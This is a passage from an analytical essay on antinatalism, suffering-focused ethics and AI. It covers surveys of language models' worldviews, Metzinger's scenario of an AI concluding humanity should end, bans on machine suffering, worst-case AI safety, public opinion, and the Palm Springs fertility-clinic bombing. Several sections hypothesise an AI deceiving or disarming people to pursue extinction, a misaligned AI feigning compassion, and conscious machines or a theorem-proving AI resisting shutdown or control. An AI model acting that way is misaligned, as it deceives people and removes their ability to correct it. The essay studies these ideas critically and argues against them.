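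Gloor would leave Metzinger's scenario as a thought experiment. For real AI, he favours a future that as many people as possible can support, with comparatively little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic failure. Universal antinatalism would probably not gain such broad support. Scenario 2 could, if its details appealed to people with very different values. He adds that people focused on suffering should not object to such a future merely because rock climbers in it are sometimes afraid of falling.

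### What language models say

There appears to be no sound study of whether today's language models endorse antinatalism or think human extinction would be good. The closest evidence is about how they describe the world. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models from six companies two surveys from human psychology, ten times each. One survey has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 5,171 adults.

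On average, the models rated the world below the human mean on all four measures. The gap was largest for "alive" and smallest for "enticing", and Claude Opus 5 came close to the human mean on every measure except "alive". The other survey has 42 questions on topics such as human nature and the purpose of life. All eight models described society as unjust, but they were also optimistic about whether life is worth living, so they were not antinatalists.

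Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one before and one after the further training that turns a model into a helpful and harmless assistant. The earlier version scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and the later one scored significantly lower on all three. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to describe the world as more harmful. They tested only one such pair, so they cannot tell which part of the training was responsible. Still, the result fits Gloor's argument, because the two versions learned from the same human writing but gave different answers after developers trained one of them further.

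The models' outlook also changed with the instructions they received. A 171-word text about mindfulness and boundless care raised their scores for "safe" and "alive", and made them less likely to say that people have an innate inclination to evil. Telling the models to act as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes lowered their scores for "good" and "safe". The human comparison group was self-selected and mostly American, so the gap between the models and humanity as a whole could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

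Models' answers to moral questions can be just as unstable. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that models' judgements are highly sensitive to prompt format, and that the way earlier researchers presented the options had distorted their results. A single answer about extinction would therefore be almost worthless as evidence of a model's views. A sound test would need to use many wordings, vary the order of the options, repeat each trial, and separate the question of whether extinction would be good from the question of whether anyone may bring it about.

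A model that mentions suffering is not necessarily a negative utilitarian. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Seven chose to pull the lever, and Claude gave minimising suffering as its reason. But Claude refused to push a person in front of the tram to stop it, because this would use the person as an instrument. A strict negative utilitarian would not treat using someone as an instrument as a reason in itself to refuse.

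Other tests address a different question or are badly designed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey of 241 models on how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. A model could give the same estimate whether it opposed extinction or favoured it, so the survey doesn't measure which outcome models prefer.

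The AI company Opper published six models' responses to a prompt claiming that peaceful extinction through antinatalism is the only viable solution to climate change. The prompt also dismissed any objection as anthropocentric bias, much as Metzinger's AI could dismiss objections as existence bias. All six models rejected the claim. But one leading prompt about climate change provides little evidence of how models would respond to antinatalism in general.

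### An AI with arbitrary goals

Metzinger distinguishes his scenario from the familiar worry that an AI could develop goals incompatible with human survival. His AI concludes that humanity should end because of how it thinks human lives go, so its conclusion is at least some evidence about those lives. An AI that killed everyone because they were in the way of its theorem-proving would do the same if every human life were wonderful, so its actions would be no more evidence that humanity ought to end than a deadly flood would be.

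A misaligned AI might still argue for antinatalism, perhaps because it expected less resistance from a shrinking population. People could examine its argument as they would anyone else's, and the argument might be good. But they should give the AI's endorsement no weight, since the AI would have endorsed the argument whether or not it was sound.

The two AIs would also probably leave different worlds behind. Metzinger's AI cares about all suffering, including any in machines, and he thinks a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw no reason to continue. A theorem-proving AI would keep running and might create minds that suffer. A pro-extinctionist could therefore welcome the first AI but dread the second. The two might be hard to tell apart, because a misaligned AI that wanted people gone would have good reason to claim it was acting out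 of compassion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and force

Metzinger imagines the AI gently pointing out its findings and trying to convince people that it is time to end biological life on Earth peacefully. He predicts that humans would "immediately declare war" on it. In the German version, he adds that the AI would know about this risk in advance.

If an AI that wants to minimise suffering expects that revealing its conclusion would start a war, it might decide to hide the conclusion, spread antinatalist ideas without revealing their source, or disarm people before telling them anything. This seems inconsistent with fully respecting their interests. But the AI has already concluded that people are unable to act in their own enlightened interest, so it might think that deceiving them is the best way to serve that interest.

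Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation gets their agreement in other ways, such as exploiting their grief or hiding the best objections. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the same method would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. If an AI could talk people into having ten children each as easily as into having none, their agreement would provide almost no evidence for antinatalism. People could partly protect themselves by taking a long time to decide and by asking critics and independently trained AIs to look for flaws in the argument.

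Changing people's brains is a harder case. Suppose the AI offers a drug that it says will remove existence bias, and everybody who takes it stops wanting to live. The AI might say they now see their situation clearly. But a drug that caused severe depression could have the same effect, so their agreement would not show which kind of drug they had taken. Scenario 2 raises a similar problem, because people whose brains the AI had redesigned might call their lives wonderful whatever those lives were like. If the changes were reversible, though, those people could try life without them and compare.

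The AI would not need anyone's agreement to use force, but its argument does not justify force. Like Benatar's arguments, the five premises are about creating new beings, so even if they are all true, they do not justify killing anyone. They give the AI a reason to discourage births, but to justify sterilising people against their will, it would also have to show that people have no right to make bad decisions about having children.

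## What these views recommend about controlling AI

Writers who apply antinatalism or suffering-focused ethics to AI mostly want people to control it more carefully. Some would ban research that might make machines conscious. Others want AI designs whose failures would cause less suffering.

### Creating machines that can suffer

Benatar's asymmetry applies to any being that can feel pain, including a machine. Suppose a company could build a sentient AI that enjoyed its work but felt brief distress whenever it made a mistake. By Benatar's reasoning, the distress would be a harm, and the AI would miss nothing if the company never built it. A negative utilitarian could accept building such a machine, since it might prevent more suffering than it felt, for example by discovering better painkillers.

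Metzinger has campaigned against creating conscious machines for well over a decade. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He had already recommended a ban within the European Union in *Should we fear* (2018). His argument runs:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
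2. Conscious machines could increase it dramatically and irreversibly.
3. Nobody can yet calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to computers as well as brains.

Conclusion: people should not run the risk until they understand it much better.

Metzinger thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering on Earth, by producing complex nervous systems, and he wants to prevent another in machines. His proposed ban could end before 2050 or continue after it, depending on what people learn in the meantime. He estimates that at most a few million policymakers, researchers and philosophers will strongly influence whether machines come to suffer, though the machines could eventually outnumber humanity.

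Metzinger doesn't claim that creating a mind is always wrong. He lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it can experience a state as its own.
- Some of its states feel bad, and it wants them to end.
- It experiences these states as simply real, rather than as representations, so it cannot distance itself from them.

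If engineers could reliably block any one of these, the machine would not suffer. It might, for example, register a frustrated preference without feeling that the frustration was its own. Benatar's asymmetry would give no reason against creating such a machine either, provided its life contained no other harm.

Companies might still prefer machines that suffer. Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could have the function of pain without the suffering. If the two cannot be separated, a ban would also deny companies the function, giving them a motive to evade it.

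The ban also complicates research into which systems can suffer. Metzinger wants scientists to do this research, but admits that it might produce the first artificial suffering. He also passes on a warning from Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, that cruel people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it. Studies of human and animal brains could continue under the ban, but they might not show whether a computer can feel anything.

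Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that Metzinger's proposal rests on a category error, like the claim that the number two is blue. He takes Metzinger to assume that any conscious machine would suffer as humans do, and replies that facts about living animals establish nothing about imaginary machines. This misreads Metzinger, who says that people can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who do not suffer, and that there may be no conscious machines for many centuries. His argument requires only a serious possibility that some future machines will suffer, and people can consider that risk in advance, as engineers consider how a bridge might collapse before anyone builds it. Krzanowski still accepts the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

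A traditional utilitarian has a better objection, that conscious machines might be happy. Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, so he gives little weight to the happiness that a ban would prevent. But people can support a temporary ban without sharing that assumption. If it turns out that conscious machines could have wonderful lives, engineers can build them later, whereas nobody could undo the suffering of machines built too early. In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Metzinger says that people who want to minimise suffering "should always err on the side of caution".

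### AI with superhuman interests

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, considers whether people might have a duty to create conscious machines. Conklin borrows the term "superbeneficiary" from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom for an AI whose interests exceed those of humans in quality or quantity. Such an AI might feel more intense pleasure than any human can, or fit years of pleasure into a day. Its makers could also copy it a million times. If people ought to produce as much pleasure as possible, they might have to create huge numbers of these AIs, even if that meant neglecting their own welfare.

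Conklin answers with an argument that some philosophers have made for having fewer children, which is that climate change threatens humanity's survival and a smaller population would reduce the threat. Conklin argues that superbeneficiaries would endanger themselves in the same way. Their hardware would need rare metals and a lot of energy, would wear out quickly, and could be destroyed by an earthquake or a wildfire. Continuing to create them would use up the materials they needed and worsen climate change for humans too. Conklin concludes that these dangers outweigh any duty to create them.

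Conklin, unlike Benatar, assumes that humanity ought to survive. Conklin's argument might justify only a temporary halt, since it would weaken if people found cleaner energy and better ways to recycle metals. Conklin doubts that recycling would improve fast enough, but a superhuman AI might help to improve it.

Benatar's asymmetry would give a more lasting reason not to create superbeneficiaries. Their pleasures, however intense, would not count in favour of creating them, but any capacity for pain would count against it. It would be especially bad to create an AI that could feel a thousand times as much pain as a human. But people who deny that there is a duty to create happy beings, as DeGrazia does, don't need either argument.

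### Making failures less terrible

Other suffering-focused writers assume that people will build advanced AI and ask how to make the results less bad. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues for focusing on preventing the worst futures rather than creating perfect ones. He imagines a 10 per cent chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and another 10 per cent chance that space settlement causes astronomical suffering.

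Suppose a future like the present contains 1 unit of suffering and the terrible one contains 1,000. Turning every future like the present into a paradise would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units. Cutting the chance of the terrible future from 10 to 9 per cent would reduce expected suffering by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, a hundred times as much. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but Gloor's conclusion holds whenever the worst futures are bad enough and people can do something about them.

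For AI, this means prioritizing measures that prevent the worst kinds of failure, which Gloor calls worst-case AI safety. People have longer to notice a mistake if they can still correct the AI. Research on bargaining between AI systems could help those systems settle conflicts without threats. Near misses also deserve special attention.

Most of these measures would appeal to people who want a long and happy human future, and Gloor expects them to agree on much of AI safety with people who mainly fear suffering. He makes an exception for when advanced AI seems very close. Developers with little time might have to choose between the approach most likely to produce a wonderful future and the one least likely to produce a terrible one. Someone who mainly feared suffering could then prefer a more limited AI, even if it made a wonderful future less likely.

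The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends similar work, including designs that make AIs less prone to destructive conflict, better security at AI companies, and coordination between those companies. It also recommends broader efforts, such as promoting moral norms against risking large-scale suffering and political institutions that make compromise easier. Narrow measures are less likely to have unexpected side effects, but broad ones could help in more possible futures.

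A sceptic could object that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect suffering thousands of years from now. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that people may not need to, because if an AI could soon make its goals permanent, it would be enough to influence which goals it had at that moment. This is a reasonable answer if people can tell which goals would lead to less suffering, but the Center admits that this could be very hard.

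The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that this work suits people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because nearly all theories count severe suffering as bad. Tobias Baumann and Vinding, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, suggest that this uncertainty favours improving the lives of future beings over increasing their number. For example, a traditional utilitarian and an antinatalist disagree about whether a billion more people should exist, but they can agree that none of those people should be tortured if they do exist.

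### An AI that serves all sentient beings

One of the best-known proposals for aligning a superintelligence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think, and then act on it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes that the AI do the same for all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds.

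Moret compares Yudkowsky's version with an AI that considered only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough thought, the men might decide to treat women fairly, but women would have good reason not to rely on that. Animals have even more reason for concern, given how people treat them now. Animals and digital minds would also be easier to harm on an enormous scale, because digital minds may be easy to copy, wild animals can go on suffering without people causing it, and people may not recognise that either is in pain.

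The AI would add new beings to the group whose wishes it served as soon as they came into existence. Moret rejects having it serve whoever would exist after it acted, because it could then create trillions of simple minds with easily satisfied wishes and neglect everyone else. Under his version, if people wanted to fill other planets with wildlife, the animals' wish not to suffer would count as soon as the animals existed. Moret thinks this would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause astronomical suffering.

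That seems too confident. His proposal settles whose wishes count, but leaves open how the AI should combine them. If it weighted beings by their intelligence, it might let billions of insects suffer to please a few people. If it gave every being an equal say, ants' wishes would vastly outnumber humans', and nobody knows what an ant would want if it could think for longer. The AI would also have to recognise which systems could suffer.

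The proposal follows only partly from the views that might favour human extinction. A negative utilitarian could support it as a safeguard against torture. But most animals and people want to go on living, and the AI would take that wish seriously. Moret considers it highly implausible that well-informed beings would want the AI to kill everyone and replace them. An antinatalist who expected such beings to choose a peaceful end to births could also be disappointed.

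Moret has two doubts about trying the proposal in practice. One is Tomasik's worry that a near miss could be worse if the AI cared about more kinds of mind. The other is that political resistance from people who want AI to serve only humans might be so strong that animals and digital minds end up worse off than if nobody had proposed including them.

### Cooperating with people who want humanity to survive

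Gloor writes that people who give priority to reducing suffering "should not increase extinction risks" and should look for more cooperative ways to improve the future. Most people want humanity to continue, and they control the governments and companies that will decide how AI develops. Many of them could agree to precautions against severe suffering that take little effort, because they also think such suffering is bad. Suppose a researcher asks an AI company to test its systems for a tendency to make cruel threats. The company might agree if she also wants its work to succeed, but it would have good reason to refuse her access if it knew she hoped its systems would kill everyone.

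Gloor recommends giving more weight to projects that benefit people with other values and less to projects that harm them. He bases this partly on the benefits of cooperation and partly on the idea that morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as compassion. He says that as long as people expect a future good enough to want, a morality that includes such respect "would certainly not welcome extinction", even if its compassionate part were mainly about suffering.

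A person who favours extinction should also allow for the chance that she is wrong. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that ending humanity would be a gain of 1 unit, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would be a loss of 20 units. The expected value of ending humanity is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so she should oppose it despite her confidence.

The result depends on the numbers she assigns. If she thinks human survival will lead to astronomical suffering, she might put the improvement at 100 units, which would make the expected value +88. There is also no agreed way to compare how much is at stake in different moral theories. Gloor himself thinks people exaggerate the argument that even slight moral doubt should make preventing extinction a top priority. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for caution, but it won't lead everyone to reject extinction.

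It gives no reason to someone who is completely certain that humanity should end. She could still benefit from bargaining, unless she had nothing to offer and nobody to offend. That might be true of a person acting alone and in secret, and if she succeeded, nobody would be left to retaliate or to distrust others who share her views.

But she would also need a reliable way to succeed. Releasing a misaligned AI would not be reliable, because she could be certain of the value premise and still not know what the AI would do. If she failed, governments might treat everyone who prioritizes reducing suffering as a threat, and nobody would listen to those people's proposals about farms or digital minds.

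Someone who was certain of her view, had nothing to lose and owned R. N. Smart's painless weapon would have no self-interested or prudential reason to cooperate. The remaining objection is that the people she would kill have a right to live, regardless of what they can offer her.

### Stopping advanced AI or steering it

Anyone who thinks nobody should ever create a sentient machine has a reason to stop advanced AI altogether, especially if nobody can tell which systems are conscious. Metzinger's ban is narrower, since it would allow research that carries no known risk of creating consciousness. Gloor concentrates on steering AI and gives very high priority to policies that would let developers work carefully and cooperate instead of racing.

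People concerned with astronomical suffering should see little harm in delay, and a pause of twenty years would give developers longer to find dangerous mistakes. The main drawback would be any suffering that a well-designed AI would have relieved during those years. A strict negative utilitarian might want a permanent pause, but that would not remove every danger, because people might settle space without superintelligent machines.

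Stopping would require nearly every capable government and company to take part, because otherwise the most careful developers would stop and the rest would continue. Metzinger has little faith in politics. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says it deliberately removed superintelligence and artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought discussing these topics would harm their marketing. He concludes that scientists must first solve these problems themselves. But scientists could hardly enforce a worldwide ban without the institutions he distrusts.

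A government could combine limited bans with careful steering, for example by forbidding attempts to build conscious machines while requiring companies to keep their other systems correctable.

### Preventing other causes of extinction

Gloor's advice about pandemics and nuclear war is less welcome to people who want humanity to survive, because he thinks preventing these disasters could do harm by making space settlement more likely. He expects most such catastrophes only to delay settlement, but he concludes that preventing all of them would make settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely.

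That figure seems to assume that a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If its probability were 10 per cent, and up to 20 per cent of such catastrophes permanently ruled out settlement, then preventing them would make settlement at most about 2 per cent more likely. The possible harm would be smaller in proportion.

Prevention could also reduce suffering. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild with worse values or in a more hostile world, and then settle space anyway. Gloor tentatively thinks this benefit does not outweigh the danger of making space settlement more likely. He is slightly more confident that making recovery after a collapse more likely would be harmful if it had no other effects. In practice it would have others. Work on emergency food supplies, for example, might only help survivors recover sooner and in better conditions.

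None of this would justify starting a pandemic. A strict consequentialist may find that hard to explain, since if preventing extinction makes the world worse, causing it would seem to make the world better. Part of the answer is cooperation, because other people can tolerate someone who donates to animal charities instead of vaccine research, but not someone who releases a virus. Gloor even accepts work against extinction as part of a fair compromise that also puts some effort into preventing astronomical suffering.

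### Controlling machines that can suffer

Strict control could itself cause suffering if AI systems are conscious. Developers restrict their systems, test them repeatedly, change their goals and switch them off. Metzinger distinguishes suffering caused by physical damage from suffering caused by frustrated long-term plans or humiliation. He imagines a machine that becomes conscious, has a strong sense of being someone, and discovers that its makers see it as a commodity.

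He also describes how such a machine might become dangerous. It might develop empathy for other suffering beings, come to see suffering as a moral problem, and then conclude that it had dignity of its own. If people refused to respect that dignity, it might decide that it owed them nothing and had a duty to defend its existence. It could be dangerous even if it was wrong about all of this. Metzinger calls the scenario speculative, but it suggests that cruel control could provoke the resistance people were trying to prevent.

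A successful ban on conscious machines would avoid this conflict, because people can restrict an unconscious system without harming it. But developers may not know whether a system is conscious. Metzinger would give moral consideration to any machine with even a rudimentary conscious model of itself, though nobody has a reliable test for one.

He suggests that machines might lack the craving for existence that evolution gave to animals. Switching off such a machine would not frustrate a wish to live, which could make control easier and kinder. Lacking this craving would not be enough to ensure control, since an AI built to prove theorems might still resist being switched off in order to finish its work. Some people would also find it troubling to design a mind not to care what happens to it.

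A negative utilitarian would compare the harm of control with the harm it prevented. As an invented example, suppose control makes a million AI systems suffer, but reduces by one in a million the chance that an uncontrolled AI creates 10<sup>16</sup> minds that suffer equally. The expected number of suffering minds would fall by 10<sup>10</sup>, ten thousand times the number that control harms. A person who believes that conscious machines have rights would not decide by counting. She might still accept control as a kind of quarantine if people avoided unnecessary cruelty and relaxed the restrictions when it was safe.

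A takeover by one AI system would free only that system, which undercuts the argument that AI systems would be better off if one of them took over. A misaligned AI could restrict, copy and delete other conscious systems whenever that was useful, and no law or campaign could make it stop.

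## Who holds these views, and what they do about them

The people discussed so far are mostly philosophers and researchers, and hardly any of them would welcome an AI takeover. They may not be typical of everyone who thinks humanity should end. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people hold this view, although the best ones are about extinction in general rather than extinction by AI.

### How many people think extinction would be good

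For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in the United States and China whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
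| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% |

About 42 of the 579 people said that extinction would be good. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so the percentages may not hold for either country as a whole. Because so few people called extinction good, a handful of careless answers could also change the result noticeably. In the Chinese survey, the researchers excluded 59 of the 202 people recruited because they failed an attention check.

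The answers also don't distinguish killing-extinction from dying-extinction. Most participants in the 2024 survey pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, but someone who answered "good" may have imagined a peaceful end. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

Most people also want governments to try to prevent human extinction. In the 2022 survey, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk, and 63 per cent agreed that this should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when the 2024 participants ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

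There is less evidence about philosophers. Knutsson quotes John Leslie's remark that "scores" of them see no moral call to keep the human race in existence. That is compatible with the claim that only a few consider extinction good, since someone can see no duty to continue the species without seeing a benefit in ending it. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophy students and professors to take a survey of roughly 50 questions. One item was the claim that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader objected that this could mean either good in itself or better than the alternative. Knutsson, who ranks an empty world first but won't call it good, would have to disagree with the item if he took it literally.

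Animal advocates may be more favourable to human extinction than other people, but Animal People Forum's *Would You Press a Button to Make Humanity Go Extinct?* bases this impression only on its author's anecdotal experience.

### How the expected future changes the answer

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans considered human extinction bad. The other 22 per cent chose "not bad", which covers both indifference and approval.

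The same survey provides some of the most relevant evidence on pessimism. Participants who expected a better future for humanity judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did those who called themselves optimistic in general (0.32). These correlations are substantial for a survey of this kind, but they do not establish that pessimism makes people think extinction is less bad. People who already dislike humanity might expect a bad future for that reason.

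Schubert and colleagues then ran an experiment based on Parfit's comparison. They described a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order then said which of the two steps down was bigger. Anyone who chose the step from 80 to 100 per cent was treating extinction as uniquely bad, which is close to the further-loss view. Other participants read versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the text included a reminder of the long-term consequences, or survival led to a future without war, crime or depression.

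| Version | British sample (1,251) | American sample (855) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently think first of the victims, and by that measure losing 80 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone. They give the lost future more weight when somebody mentions it, and much more when it is described as very good. The sterilisation version produced clearly different responses from the original in the British sample, but the difference was not statistically significant in the American one.

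Of 28 people who work to prevent extinction, or care most about doing so, 24 thought extinction uniquely bad when they read the original version, without any prompting. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Practical Ethics blog post about the research, concludes that everyone else's opinions on the matter may be relatively unstable.

None of the versions described a terrible future. If the promise of a utopia can triple the share of people who find extinction uniquely bad, a convincing account of endless factory farms or tortured digital minds might lower it. This would be easy to test, and it matters because antinatalists and negative utilitarians use such accounts to try to persuade people.

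### How people weigh suffering against happiness

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one, 474 Americans considered worlds that contained extreme happiness, similar to falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, similar to being tortured. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either happy or unhappy, and said how many had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 75 per cent. The others imagined that everyone experienced both states, and said what share of the time had to be happy. Their average answer was nearly the same.

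This implies that happiness must outnumber suffering by about three to one. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, in which case people could demand more happiness without giving suffering extra moral weight. Caviola and colleagues therefore told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to about 62 per cent for a population, or roughly 1.6 to one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, as a traditional utilitarian would say.

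In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, the reviewer Bruers objects that the question's framing may bias the result and suggests reversing that framing. The objection is reasonable, since participants had to say how much happiness was enough and may have felt that a good world needs a comfortable majority.

Even if the averages are right, they are far from strict negative utilitarianism. On average, these participants accepted a world in which a quarter of people felt as if they were being tortured, while a strict negative utilitarian would reject a world in which even one person did. In the earlier example of four futures, a misaligned takeover ranked above flawed human control only if suffering counted at least 49 times as much as happiness. A small minority could still hold much stronger views than the average.

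The participants also disagreed with antinatalists about new lives. In another experiment, 157 people imagined adding one person to a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy. They thought an extremely happy person would improve the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one would worsen it. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to count for more. Caviola and colleagues also describe a study by the economist Dean Spears, in which nearly 75 per cent of participants thought that a child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant to a couple's decision to have it. Only 15 per cent thought, like Benatar, that the suffering alone was relevant.

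People can also judge a world better and still be unwilling to bring it about. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues cite, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and 13 said they would refuse however many people received the pleasure. The sample is too small to generalise from, but the answers fit a side constraint against harming one person to benefit others.

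The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses research by Caviola and colleagues to argue that ordinary people's views favour preventing futures with many miserable beings. The results give some support to that claim but almost none to the value premise, because people who think additional happy lives improve the world have a reason to want humanity to continue.

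### Antinatalist views and dark personality traits

The most widely reported finding about antinatalists is unflattering and comes from *What's up with anti-natalists?* (Schönegger, 2021), a survey of 194 Americans on an online work platform. They rated their agreement with four statements: a summary of Benatar's asymmetry, a shorter version of it, an argument from the harm humans do, and the claim that parents who expect their child to be miserable should not have one. They also completed questionnaires on depression and on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

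On average, participants agreed only with the statement about miserable children, and only slightly. Those who agreed more with the four statements overall tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.62), depression (0.54), Machiavellianism (0.49) and narcissism (0.29). Willingness to take risks made no difference. When Schönegger surveyed 99 of the participants again two months later, the correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism were 0.50 and 0.47, but there was no longer a correlation with narcissism.

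"Psychopathy" here means a score on nine questionnaire items, not a diagnosis. Schönegger surveyed members of the public and did not seek out self-described antinatalists or philosophers who defend the view. Most people who scored high on psychopathy may never have heard of Benatar, and the survey cannot establish what his readers are like.

Part of the correlation may also come from people who click "agree" without reading carefully. Schönegger excluded 82 people who could not summarise one of the antinatalist statements in their own words. When he put them back in, the correlation with narcissism rose from 0.29 to 0.47, as one would expect if inattentive people had agreed with everything. Careless agreement probably does not explain the whole result, since the correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism persisted among people who had passed the check twice.

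PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common among those who believe procreation* (2022) quotes Schönegger's warning against generalising from single studies. He also pointed out that nobody had validated his measure of antinatalism. Schönegger, Maier and Bastos have since tried to provide a validated measure in *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*. They developed the scale through four studies with 1,088 participants in total, starting with 22 statements from the philosophical literature and reducing them to 12 for further testing.

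Studies of "antinatalists" can describe very different people because there is no common measure of antinatalism. *The Causes and Role of Antinatalism in Poland* classifies 38 per cent of 1,240 survey respondents as antinatalists, counting anyone who has no children and wants none. This definition would include a woman who thinks childbearing is wonderful but prefers her career, and exclude a father of three who has come to believe that having children was wrong.

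Studies of personality cannot show whether the arguments for or against antinatalism are sound. If every antinatalist were a psychopath, Harman's objection to Benatar and Benatar's reply would be as strong as they are now. But personality can matter when the only evidence for a claim is that people find it intuitive. Schönegger suggests that depressed people might see life more accurately than others, or might underestimate how good it is, and he cannot tell from his data which is true. He leans towards the view that people who score high on depression and the dark traits are worse placed to judge antinatalism.

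Another of his correlations is more relevant to the means premise. The same participants were asked whether they would sacrifice one person for the greater good, for example by pushing a man in front of a trolley. Those who agreed more with antinatalist statements were more willing to make the sacrifice, with a correlation of 0.40. But the emergencies were imaginary, and being willing to push the man in a thought experiment does not mean planning to hurt anyone.

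### Online forums and the Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He destroyed the building and killed himself. De Avila (2025), in *Man Charged With Providing Explosive Materials for Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bombing*, reports that he injured four other people.

The official account of Bartkus's motive comes from an affidavit that investigators filed in court. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises the affidavit and attributes the attack to a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". The FBI called the attack terrorism. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), Bartkus described himself as "anti-life" and called IVF the epitome of pro-life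 ideology in a recording that investigators attribute to him.

In June, prosecutors charged Daniel Park, 32, with supplying materials for the bomb. An official said the two men had met in antinatalist forums and bonded over a shared belief that people shouldn't exist, OPB reported. According to court papers cited in AM 920 The Answer's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs fertility*, Park had posted in an antinatalist forum on Reddit for nearly a decade and had written in 2016 about recruiting others. His relatives told investigators that he made pro-mortalist statements. Park died in federal custody later in June, before the case went to trial, KIRO 7 reported.

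The Department of Justice describes the ideology as the belief that it is wrong for people to be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. Most antinatalists keep these two views separate. Anyone who objects to birth for lack of consent should also object to a bombing, because its victims did not consent either. Efilism, which condemns life itself, is closer to the outlook in the recording.

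Still, antinatalist ideas probably had something to do with the attack. A fertility clinic is an obvious target for someone who thinks that creating people is a terrible wrong, and few other people would choose one. The ideas could help explain the choice of target even if they don't explain why Bartkus turned to violence. When investigators charged Park, they had not said why Bartkus chose that particular clinic. The case also doesn't establish how common pro-mortalism is in antinatalist forums, since two members could share a view that most of the others rejected.

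The best-known advocates of these views reject what he did. Long before the attack, Benatar had argued that death harms the person who dies, Häyry had insisted that extinction must be voluntary, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement had ruled out killing. Violence also appears to be very rare among people who favour extinction. If only 1 per cent of American adults thought extinction would be good, a much smaller share than Coleman and colleagues found, that would still be more than two and a half million people. Even dozens of attacks like this one would involve a tiny fraction of them.

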